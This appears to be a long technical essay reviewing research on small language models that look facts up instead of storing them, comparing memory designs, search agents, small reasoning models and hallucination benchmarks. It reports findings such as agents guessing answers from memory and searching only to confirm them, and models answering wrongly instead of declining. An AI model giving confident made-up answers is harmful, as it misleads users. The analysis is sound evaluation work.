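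A fairer test compares the main network with an ordinary model that had the same training. With its store off, Co-LMLM scored 9.2% on TriviaQA, half the ordinary model's score, and 33.3% on T-REx, where the ordinary model scored 50.5%. Together with the high error on hidden facts during training, these results are strong evidence that the network knew less. It did better than the ordinary model on FactScore, perhaps because a model can raise that score by making vaguer claims.

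Apple's anchors show no such drop. Pouransari and colleagues trained an ordinary 410-million-parameter model on the full 2.2 trillion tokens, and it scored 41.1% on specific knowledge. The anchor of that size scored 41.8% with only the generic block. Providing a separate memory for facts was apparently not enough to keep them out of the main network, at least judging by these mixed tests. The skipped loss in Co-LMLM accounts for the difference, because it removed the incentive to learn facts.

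### Whether it reasons better

In the strongest version of the cognitive core proposal, a network that stores fewer facts has more capacity left for reasoning. Engram's five-point gain on BBH is the best evidence for this, but Cheng and colleagues explain the gain differently. They say that looking up a phrase saved the network several layers of work, which gave it more processing steps. The same gain could occur in a network that still held every fact.

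Apple's anchor with the generic block scored 55.5% on common knowledge, compared with 53.2% for the ordinary model with equal training. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that moving rare facts into the bank helped the anchor. But the generic block also added 50 million parameters, which could account for some of the 2.3-point difference. The tests covered reading and common sense, and the researchers left improving reasoning to future work.

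Co-LMLM is the clearest case of a network that stores less factual knowledge. Its general language scores were about the same as before, so any spare capacity did not noticeably improve them. Models this small may have too little training in reasoning for these tests to reveal a benefit.

| Design | Largest main network | Largest memory |
|---|---|---|
| Engram | 552 billion parameters | 196 billion parameters |
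| Apple's hierarchical memories | 1.4 billion parameters | 21.1 billion parameters |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million parameters | 2.2 billion text entries |
| Memorization sinks | 1.7 billion parameters, including sinks | Part of the same network |

Only Engram has reached the scale at which models reason well, and it does the least to keep facts out of the main network. Comparing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its predecessor can't settle the question either, because the two models differ in several other ways, including how they handle attention and divide their layers between reading and writing.

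A direct test could use smaller models, since MobileLLM-R1 solved some competition mathematics problems despite its small size. Researchers could train two models of that size on the same text, one with the ordinary loss and the other with a loss that skips facts. They could then give both the same training in reasoning and compare them on problems that supply all the necessary facts.

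## Whether looking facts up can replace knowing them

A memory like Engram or Co-LMLM's store has to be in place during training. A search engine works with any model that can write a query, and it covers new facts without retraining the model. Goedecke imagines a model with 3 billion parameters or fewer that uses all of them to look things up and reason about the results.

On the view that looking facts up can replace knowing them, a model only has to read and reason, and a search engine supplies the facts. Small models can already do much of the reading. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 926 questions that each required several facts and that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly with a search tool. They gave the text the larger model had found to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 74.7% correctly, compared with 47.9% without that text. (The paper also reports 47.9% for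 a similar model on other questions, so the baseline may not come from the same 926.) They conclude that the main obstacle for small models is finding information, not reasoning about it. But the small model still missed a quarter of the questions, and a larger model had done the searching.

### One question, step by step

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of AI agents that search the web, includes roughly this question. A piece of software with a security flaw takes its name from a term for a measure of labour. A health agency whose acronym is also an English question word published a report on that measure about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America. The software's developer is Canadian, and its name contains a word for a bird that builds a home. What is the software called?

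The answer is WorkTime. To find it, an agent goes through four steps, usually more than once:

1. **Notice the gap.** The agent separates the clues it can settle itself from those it can't. If it knows that the agency is the WHO and that the eclipse was in 2024, it can date the report to about 2021. Otherwise it needs extra searches before it can start.
2. **Write the query.** "Software named after labour" is too vague. To search for flaws in Canadian time-tracking software, the agent has to know that companies use such programs to monitor employees.
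3. **Judge the results.** Several products may fit. The agent has to spot the word for a nesting bird in a company's name, and decide whether a page is reliable.
4. **Combine them.** The agent checks that one product fits every clue.

Every step uses background knowledge, but most of it is common, and only the details of the product and its flaw are obscure. This fits Karpathy's proposal to keep a basic curriculum and drop the rest.

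### Knowing enough to ask

Current search agents know far more than this example requires, and they rely on that knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six large models on BrowseComp, an older set of 1,266 hard browsing questions. With no tools and four attempts per question, the models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions. When they could search a fixed collection of documents, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from something they had read. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

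The models also did worse with a search tool than without one when the researchers had removed every document that supported the answers. Their average accuracy was 6.2% with the tool and 26.1% without it. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it.

Guessing and checking is a sensible way to search, though, and a model told to rely on documents may drop a correct guess when it finds no support. Some models may also have seen the questions in training. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools, even though it was the smallest open model in the study and factual recall normally rises with size.

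To remove the advantage of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model answered even 2% of them without tools. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores, though the abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points. Human searchers solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions were probably no harder to research.

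The drop shows how much remembered answers had helped. But the agents still found many answers they could not have known, about as many as the human searchers did. This weakens the objection that a model must already know a fact to find it. It doesn't show that an agent could find them without background knowledge, because the models with published sizes had at least 230 billion parameters and lacked only the recent facts.

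### Small models with search tools

Small agents are a better test because they store fewer facts of every kind. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a local copy of 32 million web pages to train a 4-billion-parameter model to search. *RE-TRAC* (2026) and *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) describe agents of the same size, and *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a general model with search tools. The table compares their scores with those of larger models, all with search. GAIA covers varied assistant tasks, and Xbench-DeepSearch tests multi-step search.

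| Model | GAIA (%) | Xbench-DeepSearch (%) | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 69.9 | 75.0 | – |
| AgentCPM-Explore-4B | 63.9 | 70.0 | 24.1 |
| RE-TRAC-4B | 70.4 | 76.6 | 30.0 |
| LiteResearcher-4B | 71.3 | 78.0 | 27.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 70.9 | 75.0 | 43.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71.2 | 66.0 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.5 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 76.4 | 77.8 | 54.9 |

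The small agents matched much larger models on the first two tests, but most of the larger models did far better on BrowseComp. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. *LiveBrowseComp* used a different set-up and measured 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on BrowseComp, 16 points below the figure in the table. The larger models date from 2025, and their successors are stronger.

Search can still make up for a very large difference in size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 20.4% of BrowseComp without tools in four attempts, less than LiteResearcher-4B scored with search. The remaining gap between small and large agents could come from knowledge, reasoning or the handling of long documents. LiteResearcher-4B, for example, had to compress its earlier steps into one-sentence summaries to fit BrowseComp into its context window.

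Small models also tend to search too little, which training can partly correct. Liu and colleagues found that small Qwen3 models searched less often than large ones, despite having less factual knowledge. Training them to copy a larger model's searches helped only a little, because the larger model had answered parts of each question from memory. The researchers then trained only on examples in which the larger model looked everything up. On HotpotQA, whose questions usually combine two or more facts from Wikipedia, this raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.3 to 57.6, close to the 32-billion-parameter model's 60.3. On a version of BrowseComp, the smaller model scored only 10.0, compared with 21.0 for the larger one.

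### Knowing when to search

A model that searches only when necessary has to recognise what it doesn't know. In *Evolve*, Hovagimian (2026) argues that small models are too unreliable to decide when to search. Evolve combines a 2-billion-parameter model with a store of encyclopedia-style articles, which a large "teacher" model writes whenever the store lacks something. The small model must consult the store for every factual question. Hovagimian's main evidence for this rule is that the small model answered 28% of 250 MMLU questions wrongly "with full confidence".

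This is weak evidence, because the model scored 70.4% on those questions, so the 28% is nearly all of its errors. Hovagimian reports no measurement of confidence, and a model that has to choose one of four options will seldom hedge. A model with 95% confidence in its right answers and 40% in its wrong ones would produce the same figure, even though its confidence would be a good indicator of which answers were wrong.

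In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues estimated how likely each model was to know the answer to each of its search queries, then made it answer from memory the ones it was most likely to know. Qwen3-32B lost only 0.6 points on HotpotQA when it answered 10% of its queries this way. Two trained versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 4.8 and 9.0 points when they answered just 5%. The small model apparently knew few useful facts, but the researchers describe their estimates as well calibrated, which means the estimates correctly indicated how little it knew.

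*AdaSearch* (2025) found the opposite mistake in agents with up to 7 billion parameters, which often searched when they could have answered correctly without searching. Training them to decide when to search removed many of the unnecessary searches and barely lowered accuracy. A model that stores few facts should still search when its answer is uncertain, because skipping a needed search can produce a wrong answer, while an unnecessary search wastes time.

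In Evolve's other tests, a small model's score rose from 30.4% to 82.4% on TriviaQA, and from 33.0% to 84.0% on a set of mostly specialist questions, when it was given articles containing the facts. The teacher, a large model, wrote those articles, so the facts still had to come from a large model. The small model also made mistakes when it had the right article, and once answered that the United States gave the Statue of Liberty to France. On MMLU, where it could already answer many questions without the articles, relying only on them lowered its score from 70.4% to 66.8%.

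### Learning to search during pretraining

Models usually learn to search only after pretraining. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, introduced Search-Native Pretraining, which puts searches into the pretraining text itself. They did this in three steps:

1. A large model, GLM-5.2, read 10,000 Wikipedia articles and marked places where a search would help predict a coming fact. After "Dante Alighieri was born in", for example, a search could supply "May 1265". It wrote each query from the preceding text alone, so that the answer would not slip into the query.
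2. A smaller model learned from these examples and annotated the rest of the training text. It inserted a query wherever it gave the marker that starts one a probability of at least 5%.
3. A keyword search of 134 million web documents supplied the results. The researchers discarded any search whose results shared too few words with the text that followed.

The training loss has the same form as Co-LMLM's, but it excludes the search results instead of the facts. The model still learns to predict the facts in the original document, but it can often read a search result first, so it has less need to memorise them.

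The researchers trained a model with 360 million parameters on Wikipedia and models with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion on educational web text. (These counts leave out some embedding tables, which bring the largest to 5.5 billion.) They compared each with an ordinary model of the same design that used about the same computation. The table gives the average accuracy of the models trained on web text on eight sets of factual questions, answered with web search. The two stages use different scoring, so scores are comparable only within a stage.

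| Parameters | Ordinary, pretraining only | Search-native, pretraining only | Ordinary, after search training | Search-native, after search training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 39.4 |

The early gap was large partly because the ordinary models had never seen search results inside a text. Further training on about 53,000 conversations, a fifth of them prepared for searches, reduced the gap to between 2.5 and 3.8 points. With a more typical training mix, it stayed between 5.7 and 7.4 points. Early training in search therefore helps, but developers can add most of the skill later. Ponkshe and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, which might narrow the gap further.

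The smallest web-trained model used about 6,700 times less pretraining computation than the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, but with search it scored slightly higher than SmolLM3 did without it (24.8% against 23.6%). The search-native models still memorised facts, however. Before further training, the largest scored 14.6% without search, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary model. They also reasoned no better than ordinary models. On tests of language and common sense, the largest scored 53.5%, against 56.0% for its ordinary counterpart, and the two scored about the same after search training. As with Co-LMLM, these results provide no evidence that storing fewer facts leaves more capacity for reasoning.

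### Recognising a false source

A model that relies on search can repeat the errors it finds. Ponkshe and colleagues edited texts to support false statements, such as that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879. After search training, these texts pushed search-native models further towards the false answer than they pushed ordinary models. The researchers present this responsiveness as a strength, but it helps only when the source is right, for example when it corrects a model's outdated facts. The search-native models also correctly answered at most 3.2% of questions with a false premise, compared with 5.6% to 6.5% for the ordinary models, so both kinds usually failed to reject a mistaken assumption.

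A model can compare sources to catch errors, which is one of the five search skills that Qu and colleagues train. This works when the sources' errors are independent, but several websites may copy the same mistake. The model then needs to know something about the websites or the subject to decide which websites to trust.

It is difficult to measure how much background knowledge helps here. *DeepStress* (2026) gives agents false documents on two sets of questions. It assumes that models may be able to answer the first set from memory but can't answer the second, BrowseComp-Plus. But in *LiveBrowseComp*, large models answered between 20% and 44% of BrowseComp-Plus questions without any documents, so comparing the two sets may not cleanly isolate the effect of background knowledge.

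### Connections nobody asked about

Suppose someone asks how to keep cut lilies fresh and mentions having a cat. Lilies are poisonous to cats. A model that knows this can warn the user, but one that doesn't has no obvious reason to look it up.

A developer could have the model check for hazards before giving advice, which would take more searches, or include facts about hazards in its basic curriculum. Neither approach covers connections the developer didn't anticipate. Hovagimian expects such links to emerge as the store grows, for example when a question about protein folding brings up an old article on thermodynamics. That example is only an illustration, and similarity search is least likely to find links between subjects that seem unrelated.

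The closest experiment is Wang and colleagues' age comparison. Nothing in the question indicated which facts mattered, and the model with those facts in its parameters did best. The browsing tests don't measure this ability, because each gives the agent a definite question to answer. This objection has less evidence for or against it than the other objections to lookup.

### The time each lookup takes

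Searching the live web is slow. Qu and colleagues report that their local search engine takes about 0.15 seconds per query, roughly ten times faster than an online one. Their local page reader takes about 0.17 seconds, about 46 times faster than the online service. These figures imply that an online search takes about 1.5 seconds and reading a page online takes about 8. Three searches and two pages would therefore take about 20 seconds, and hard questions need many more of both.

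A local store reduces the delay. In Evolve, the small model took 2.0 seconds to answer from memory and 8.4 seconds when the store started empty. Once the store had filled and the system had merged overlapping articles, the time fell to 5.7 seconds. Lookup is slower than recall by a large model in a data centre, but a phone can hardly run such a model. The delay matters most in long reasoning that needs a new fact at every step.

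### Looking up procedures

Search can also supply methods. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) built a store of about 32 million short procedures from the written reasoning of other models. Each entry pairs a small question with a general description of how to solve it, without the specific calculations. An entry might explain how to break a problem into cases or check a result.

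When a model starts on a problem, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning that makes it describe a similar, more basic problem. The system then searches for procedures for that basic problem, and the model makes separate attempts using different procedures. The system favours short attempts because long reasoning is often a sign of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues tested three reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. The table gives averages of their published scores, with up to eight attempts per problem.

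| What the model received | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 |
| Documents from a fixed collection | 43.7 |
| Pages from Google | 51.1 |
| Openings of complete worked solutions | 44.4 |
| Nothing, with short attempts favoured | 53.3 |
| Procedures, with short attempts favoured | 58.0 |

About 3 of the 8 points gained came from favouring short attempts and the other 5 from the procedures. Ordinary documents helped little or hurt performance, so missing facts were probably not the main difficulty on these problems.

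These entries are procedural knowledge, not facts like founding years. If supplying them helps a model solve more problems, then part of what looks like reasoning ability is knowledge that a model can store or look up. In one model, procedures from programming helped more than procedures from mathematics, even on the AIME mathematics competition, so the procedures weren't simply formulas for the test problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that habits such as splitting up a problem and checking the result carry over between subjects.

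Other explanations remain possible. Different hints may help partly by making the attempts more varied, and some procedures may come from problems close to those in the tests, although the source collection had been screened for overlap. The experiment also doesn't show that a very small model could work this way, because Wu and colleagues tested no model below 7 billion parameters, and the model that searched the store had another 8 billion.

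A model also cannot look up all of its reasoning. To use a procedure, it has to recognise that the procedure fits and then carry it out correctly. It could look up instructions for those steps, but it would then have to follow them, so it must already have some ability to apply a method.

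## How well small models reason and how much they know

A model that looks up its facts still has to do its own reasoning, and a cognitive core would have to do it with few parameters. Results from two 2026 models suggest this is possible, at least for problems with checkable answers. VibeThinker-3B, with 3 billion parameters, matches models hundreds of times its size in some mathematics competitions. HRM-Text, which has 1 billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train, beats several larger models at mathematics. Small models have made much less progress on factual knowledge.

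### VibeThinker-3B

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a model they built at the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open model that Alibaba had already pretrained, and put all their effort into post-training:

1. They collected mathematics problems with reliable answers and programming problems with tests, and rewrote them into many new ones. Strong "teacher" models solved each new problem several times, and the most common answer counted as correct.
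2. The small model learned to imitate the teachers' written reasoning, with several different solutions to the same problem. A second round used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model usually got wrong.
3. Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then on programming and then on science. Software marked each attempt by comparing its answer with the known one or by running the program.
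4. The researchers gathered correct solutions from these three stages and trained a single model on them.
5. A last round of reinforcement learning taught the model to follow detailed instructions.

In the third step, problems count for more when they are neither too easy nor too hard. If the model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the problem gets the weight

w = exp(−γ · D(p, ½))

where D measures how far p is from one half and γ is a positive constant. A problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of 1. One that it nearly always or nearly never solves counts for less, because its attempts give training little contrast between what works and what doesn't.

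The table gives scores in percent. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench contain programming problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
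| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B leads Gemini 3 Pro on AIME by less than one of the competition's 30 problems, and all the large models score close to full marks. The other tests separate the models better. Even so, VibeThinker-3B is remarkably good at mathematics for its size. SmolLM3, which also has 3 billion parameters, scored 41.0% on AIME 2026.

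VibeThinker-3B does even better when it checks its own work. It writes 32 solutions to a problem, lists five key claims from each, and judges whether each claim is true. A solution's reliability is the share of its claims judged true, raised to the fifth power, so one claim judged false cuts it from 1 to 0.33. The model then picks the answer with the highest total reliability across solutions. This raised its AIME 2026 score to 97.1% but took far more computation.

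The best evidence that VibeThinker-3B isn't reciting solutions comes from LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, just before the report came out. The problems were probably too recent for the model to have memorised them. Its programs passed every hidden test in 123 of 128 submissions, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. The submissions were four attempts at each of only 32 problems, so a difference of one submission is too small to be meaningful.

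Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the other models' scores come from a mixture of reports and leaderboards rather than one common test procedure. Xu and colleagues also didn't test the effect of leaving out each training stage in turn, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the teachers and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Compression and coverage

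Xu and colleagues explain the results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving a checkable problem mostly means searching for a solution, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. The same operations work for many problems, so a model can compress them into a small, reusable core. Open-domain knowledge takes many parameters because a model has to cover each fact separately. Knowing who runs one company, for example, doesn't help it work out who runs another.

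Their main evidence for the second half is GPQA-Diamond, where VibeThinker-3B is almost 22 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. But the model is also 20 points behind on OJBench, where programs are easy to check and obscure facts help little. Judging by these two tests, the small model trails by about as much on hard reasoning as on knowledge.

GPQA-Diamond is also a poor measure of stored facts. Qwen3.5-4B has only a third more parameters than VibeThinker-3B but scored six points higher, and it beat the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air (75.0%). Training can evidently raise this score a lot. This fits Li's findings, which showed steady gains at fixed model size in a test of whether the Densing Law applies to facts.

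The self-checking results give the hypothesis better support. Checking removed 57% of VibeThinker-3B's errors on HMMT, another mathematics competition, but only 9% of its errors on GPQA-Diamond. Checking can't supply a fact the model never stored, although it can catch a slip in algebra. However, it removed only 18% of the errors on IMO-AnswerBench, so some reasoning errors are nearly as hard to correct by checking as missing facts are.

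VibeThinker-3B also answered 70.2% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly without looking anything up. Experts with doctorates answer about 65% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Three billion parameters can therefore hold a good deal of textbook science together with competition-level reasoning, which resembles Karpathy's model with a basic curriculum. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning would survive if the science were removed.

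### HRM-Text

Unlike VibeThinker-3B, which started from a pretrained base model, HRM-Text started from random parameters. Researchers at Sapient Intelligence and MIT trained it on 60 billion tokens, 40 billion of them unique. The run took 46 hours on 16 GPUs, which would cost $1,472 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The model is a kind of looped model with two modules, each containing half of the parameters outside the embeddings. The fast module runs three times, the slow one runs once, and the cycle then repeats once. These eight steps take four times as much computation as a single pass through the same parameters.

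Its training is unusual as well. Every example consists of an instruction and a response, and the loss covers only the response:

L = −log P(response | instruction)

Because the model never has to predict the instruction, each token in the instruction can attend to the instruction's later tokens as well as its earlier ones.

*HRM-Text* compares the model with open models that had far more training. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday scene. All scores are percentages.

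| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 trillion | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 7 trillion | 78.9 | 22.4 | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 trillion | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 38.4 | 24.2 | 59.6 | 77.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 | 72.7 |

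HRM-Text leads the group in mathematics and is in the middle on MMLU. The comparison probably favors HRM-Text, because it was trained only on instructions, while some of the rival scores, including Gemma's, appear to come from versions that had not yet had instruction training.

A fairer comparison is with ordinary one-billion-parameter transformers trained on the same kind of data using the same total computation. Ordinary transformers need less computation per token, so the one in the third row could train on about 170 billion tokens instead of 60 billion.

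| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicts everything | 48.4 | 35.4 | 40.6 | 32.5 |
| Transformer, predicts responses only | 69.8 | 47.0 | 47.7 | 41.6 |
| Same, reads instructions both ways | 75.1 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| HRM-Text, reads instructions both ways | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 | 63.4 |

The ordinary transformer in the third row scores slightly higher on MATH than every larger model in the previous table. Much of HRM-Text's success in mathematics therefore comes from its data and training method, and the two-module design makes a useful but smaller contribution.

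The table also shows that the extra passes brought a general improvement rather than a separation of reasoning from knowledge. They added 7.8 points on MATH, 9.5 on GSM8K and 7.6 on MMLU, and the largest gain, 16.1 points, was on HellaSwag. If the passes had improved reasoning without improving knowledge, the mathematics scores should have risen much more than MMLU. This is a rough test, because MMLU also requires reasoning.

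### What the small models got from larger ones

The figures of 40 billion tokens and $1,472 leave out the work of producing the training text. *HRM-Text* labels the responses in its mathematics, textbook exercise and rewritten Wikipedia data as mostly synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Those models were pretrained on far more data. VibeThinker-3B likewise learned from its teacher models' solutions before it attempted problems by itself.

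This is what Karpathy expected when he argued that models have to grow before they can shrink. It means that HRM-Text is not evidence that 40 billion tokens of ordinary text would be enough to learn to reason, or that a developer could have produced such a model before there were large ones to write its training data. The small models are no less capable as a result.

HRM-Text may also have trained on questions like those in its tests. Its largest data source, FLAN, turns older language datasets into instructions, and these probably include the training questions from several of the tests. Another source, AMPS, comes from the paper that introduced MATH. Training on such questions is legitimate, but a model trained on many of them can score well without being equally good at unfamiliar tasks.

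The researchers checked the training data for test questions. On DROP, a test of reading and simple calculation, 2,960 of 9,536 questions overlapped heavily with the training data. HRM-Text scored 85.5% on those and 81.1% on the questions with no overlap. The second score is still well above the best comparison model's 71.5%, so copied questions can't explain its lead. However, a search for matching text doesn't detect training on similar questions.

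### Tasks without a quick check

Both models perform best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. VibeThinker-3B's developers recommend it for such tasks, and Raschka notes that they did not train it to call tools or work as a programming agent. It would therefore need further training to run the searches described in the previous section.

There is little independent evidence on other tasks. In *I tested this model*, a Hugging Face user reported that VibeThinker-3B was much worse than Qwen3.5-4B at turning research papers into programs for linear algebra. The developers called the criticism fair and said they had concentrated on competitive programming. One user's report is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the model's training.

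The small Qwen3.5 models can use tools, so they better show what models of this size can do as agents. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* (2026) lists results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support calls, but only 18.2% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests software engineering and system administration. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 86.8% and 24.2%, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026). So small models can already follow a support procedure reliably, but they usually fail at difficult technical work. Such work requires both long reasoning and knowledge of many programs, and we can't tell from the scores which of the two the models lack.

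Small models also make up for some of their size by generating more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model produced about 240 million tokens on the company's Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks, while the 397-billion-parameter model in the same family produced 86 million. Comparing parameter counts alone therefore overstates how much compute the small model saves, though it does use much less per token.

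HRM-Text's results on everyday common sense are mixed. It scored 63.4% on HellaSwag, below five of the six models its developers compared it with. It came first on WinoGrande, which requires working out which noun a word refers to, with 72.4%. Common sense consists partly of many small associations, such as what people do after putting on a coat, and a model trained on little ordinary prose may have missed some of them. Xu and colleagues report no tests of everyday common sense.

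Neither report includes problems with deliberately unfamiliar rules, like those in KOR-Bench. The LeetCode problems were new, but VibeThinker-3B had been trained extensively on problems of that type. A test with invented rules would better show whether the model's reasoning core is as general as the hypothesis requires.

### How many facts small models know

The two reports also don't test recall of obscure facts, so the best evidence comes from other small models. Feldman and colleagues trained an ordinary model for comparison that could answer almost no SimpleQA questions, but it was very small. AA-Omniscience provides more informative scores for models with a few billion parameters.

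Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis introduced this test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Each question has one short answer that an expert might know, such as the heat content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. Models take the test closed-book and are told to answer only when confident. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

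If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. It roughly measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know, although a model can also be wrong because it has learned something false.

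Qwen3.5-4B answered 12.8% of the 6,000 questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 80%. It gave about 770 right answers and 4,190 wrong ones, and the remaining 1,040 were partly right or unanswered. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives an index of −57. The table compares it with other models on the original version of the test.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
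|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | – |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 86 |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 30% with a hundred times as many parameters. The figures for the largest Qwen model come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*.

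New training methods improved recall much less. Qwen3.5-4B scored 27 on the Intelligence Index, up from 18 for the previous 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose only from 12.7% to 12.8%. This is one pair of models, but the result matches what Li found across a hundred, using different questions. It is also better evidence for the coverage part of Xu and colleagues' hypothesis than their own GPQA scores, because most AA-Omniscience questions require little reasoning.

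### Guessing without knowing

The rates in the right-hand column of the table don't track model size or accuracy. The largest Qwen3.5 model was more than twice as accurate as the smallest, but it was slightly more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one. Claude 4.5 Haiku was only a little more accurate than the small Qwen models but guessed about a third as often. Jackson and colleagues also found that a model's overall ability did not reliably predict its factual knowledge or its tendency to guess.

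A high hallucination rate produces fewer wrong answers in a model that knows more. GPT-5.5's 86% rate applies only to the 43% of questions it couldn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Qwen3.5-4B gave wrong answers to about 70%. Declining to answer when it doesn't know is therefore more important for a small model than for a large one, because there are more questions it can't answer.

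Recent large models still differ widely in how often they hallucinate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort. It reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October. Both models are highly capable, so ability alone doesn't stop a model from guessing.

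Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Very small models can also learn not to guess when they don't know the answer. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports an Omniscience Index of −83 for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered at least 83% of questions wrongly. The company's later LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of only 8%, far below GPT-6 Astra's, but it scores just 6 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Liquid AI*.

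Such a low rate could mean that LFM3-1.7B declines mainly the questions it would get wrong, or that it declines nearly everything. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model which refused every question would have an index of zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Refusing too often matters less for a model with a search tool, because each refusal can trigger a search. Such a model would be slower than one that searched only when its own answer was likely to be wrong, but it would seldom give a user a made-up answer when it could have looked one up.

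## What training data a model needs in order to learn to reason

HRM-Text became good at mathematics after training on only 40 billion unique tokens, so a model does not need most of the internet to learn some reasoning. It may still need text that is full of facts. If developers could leave most facts out of the training data, they would not have to remove them from the model later, but the documents that contain those facts may also teach the model to reason. To find out whether they do, researchers have traced models' answers back to training documents and trained new models on restricted data.

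### Tracing answers to documents

The direct way to learn whether a document matters is to train the model again without it and compare the answers. That would cost far too much for millions of documents, so Laura Ruis and colleagues, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result with influence functions. The influence of a document x on an answer is approximately

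influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ)

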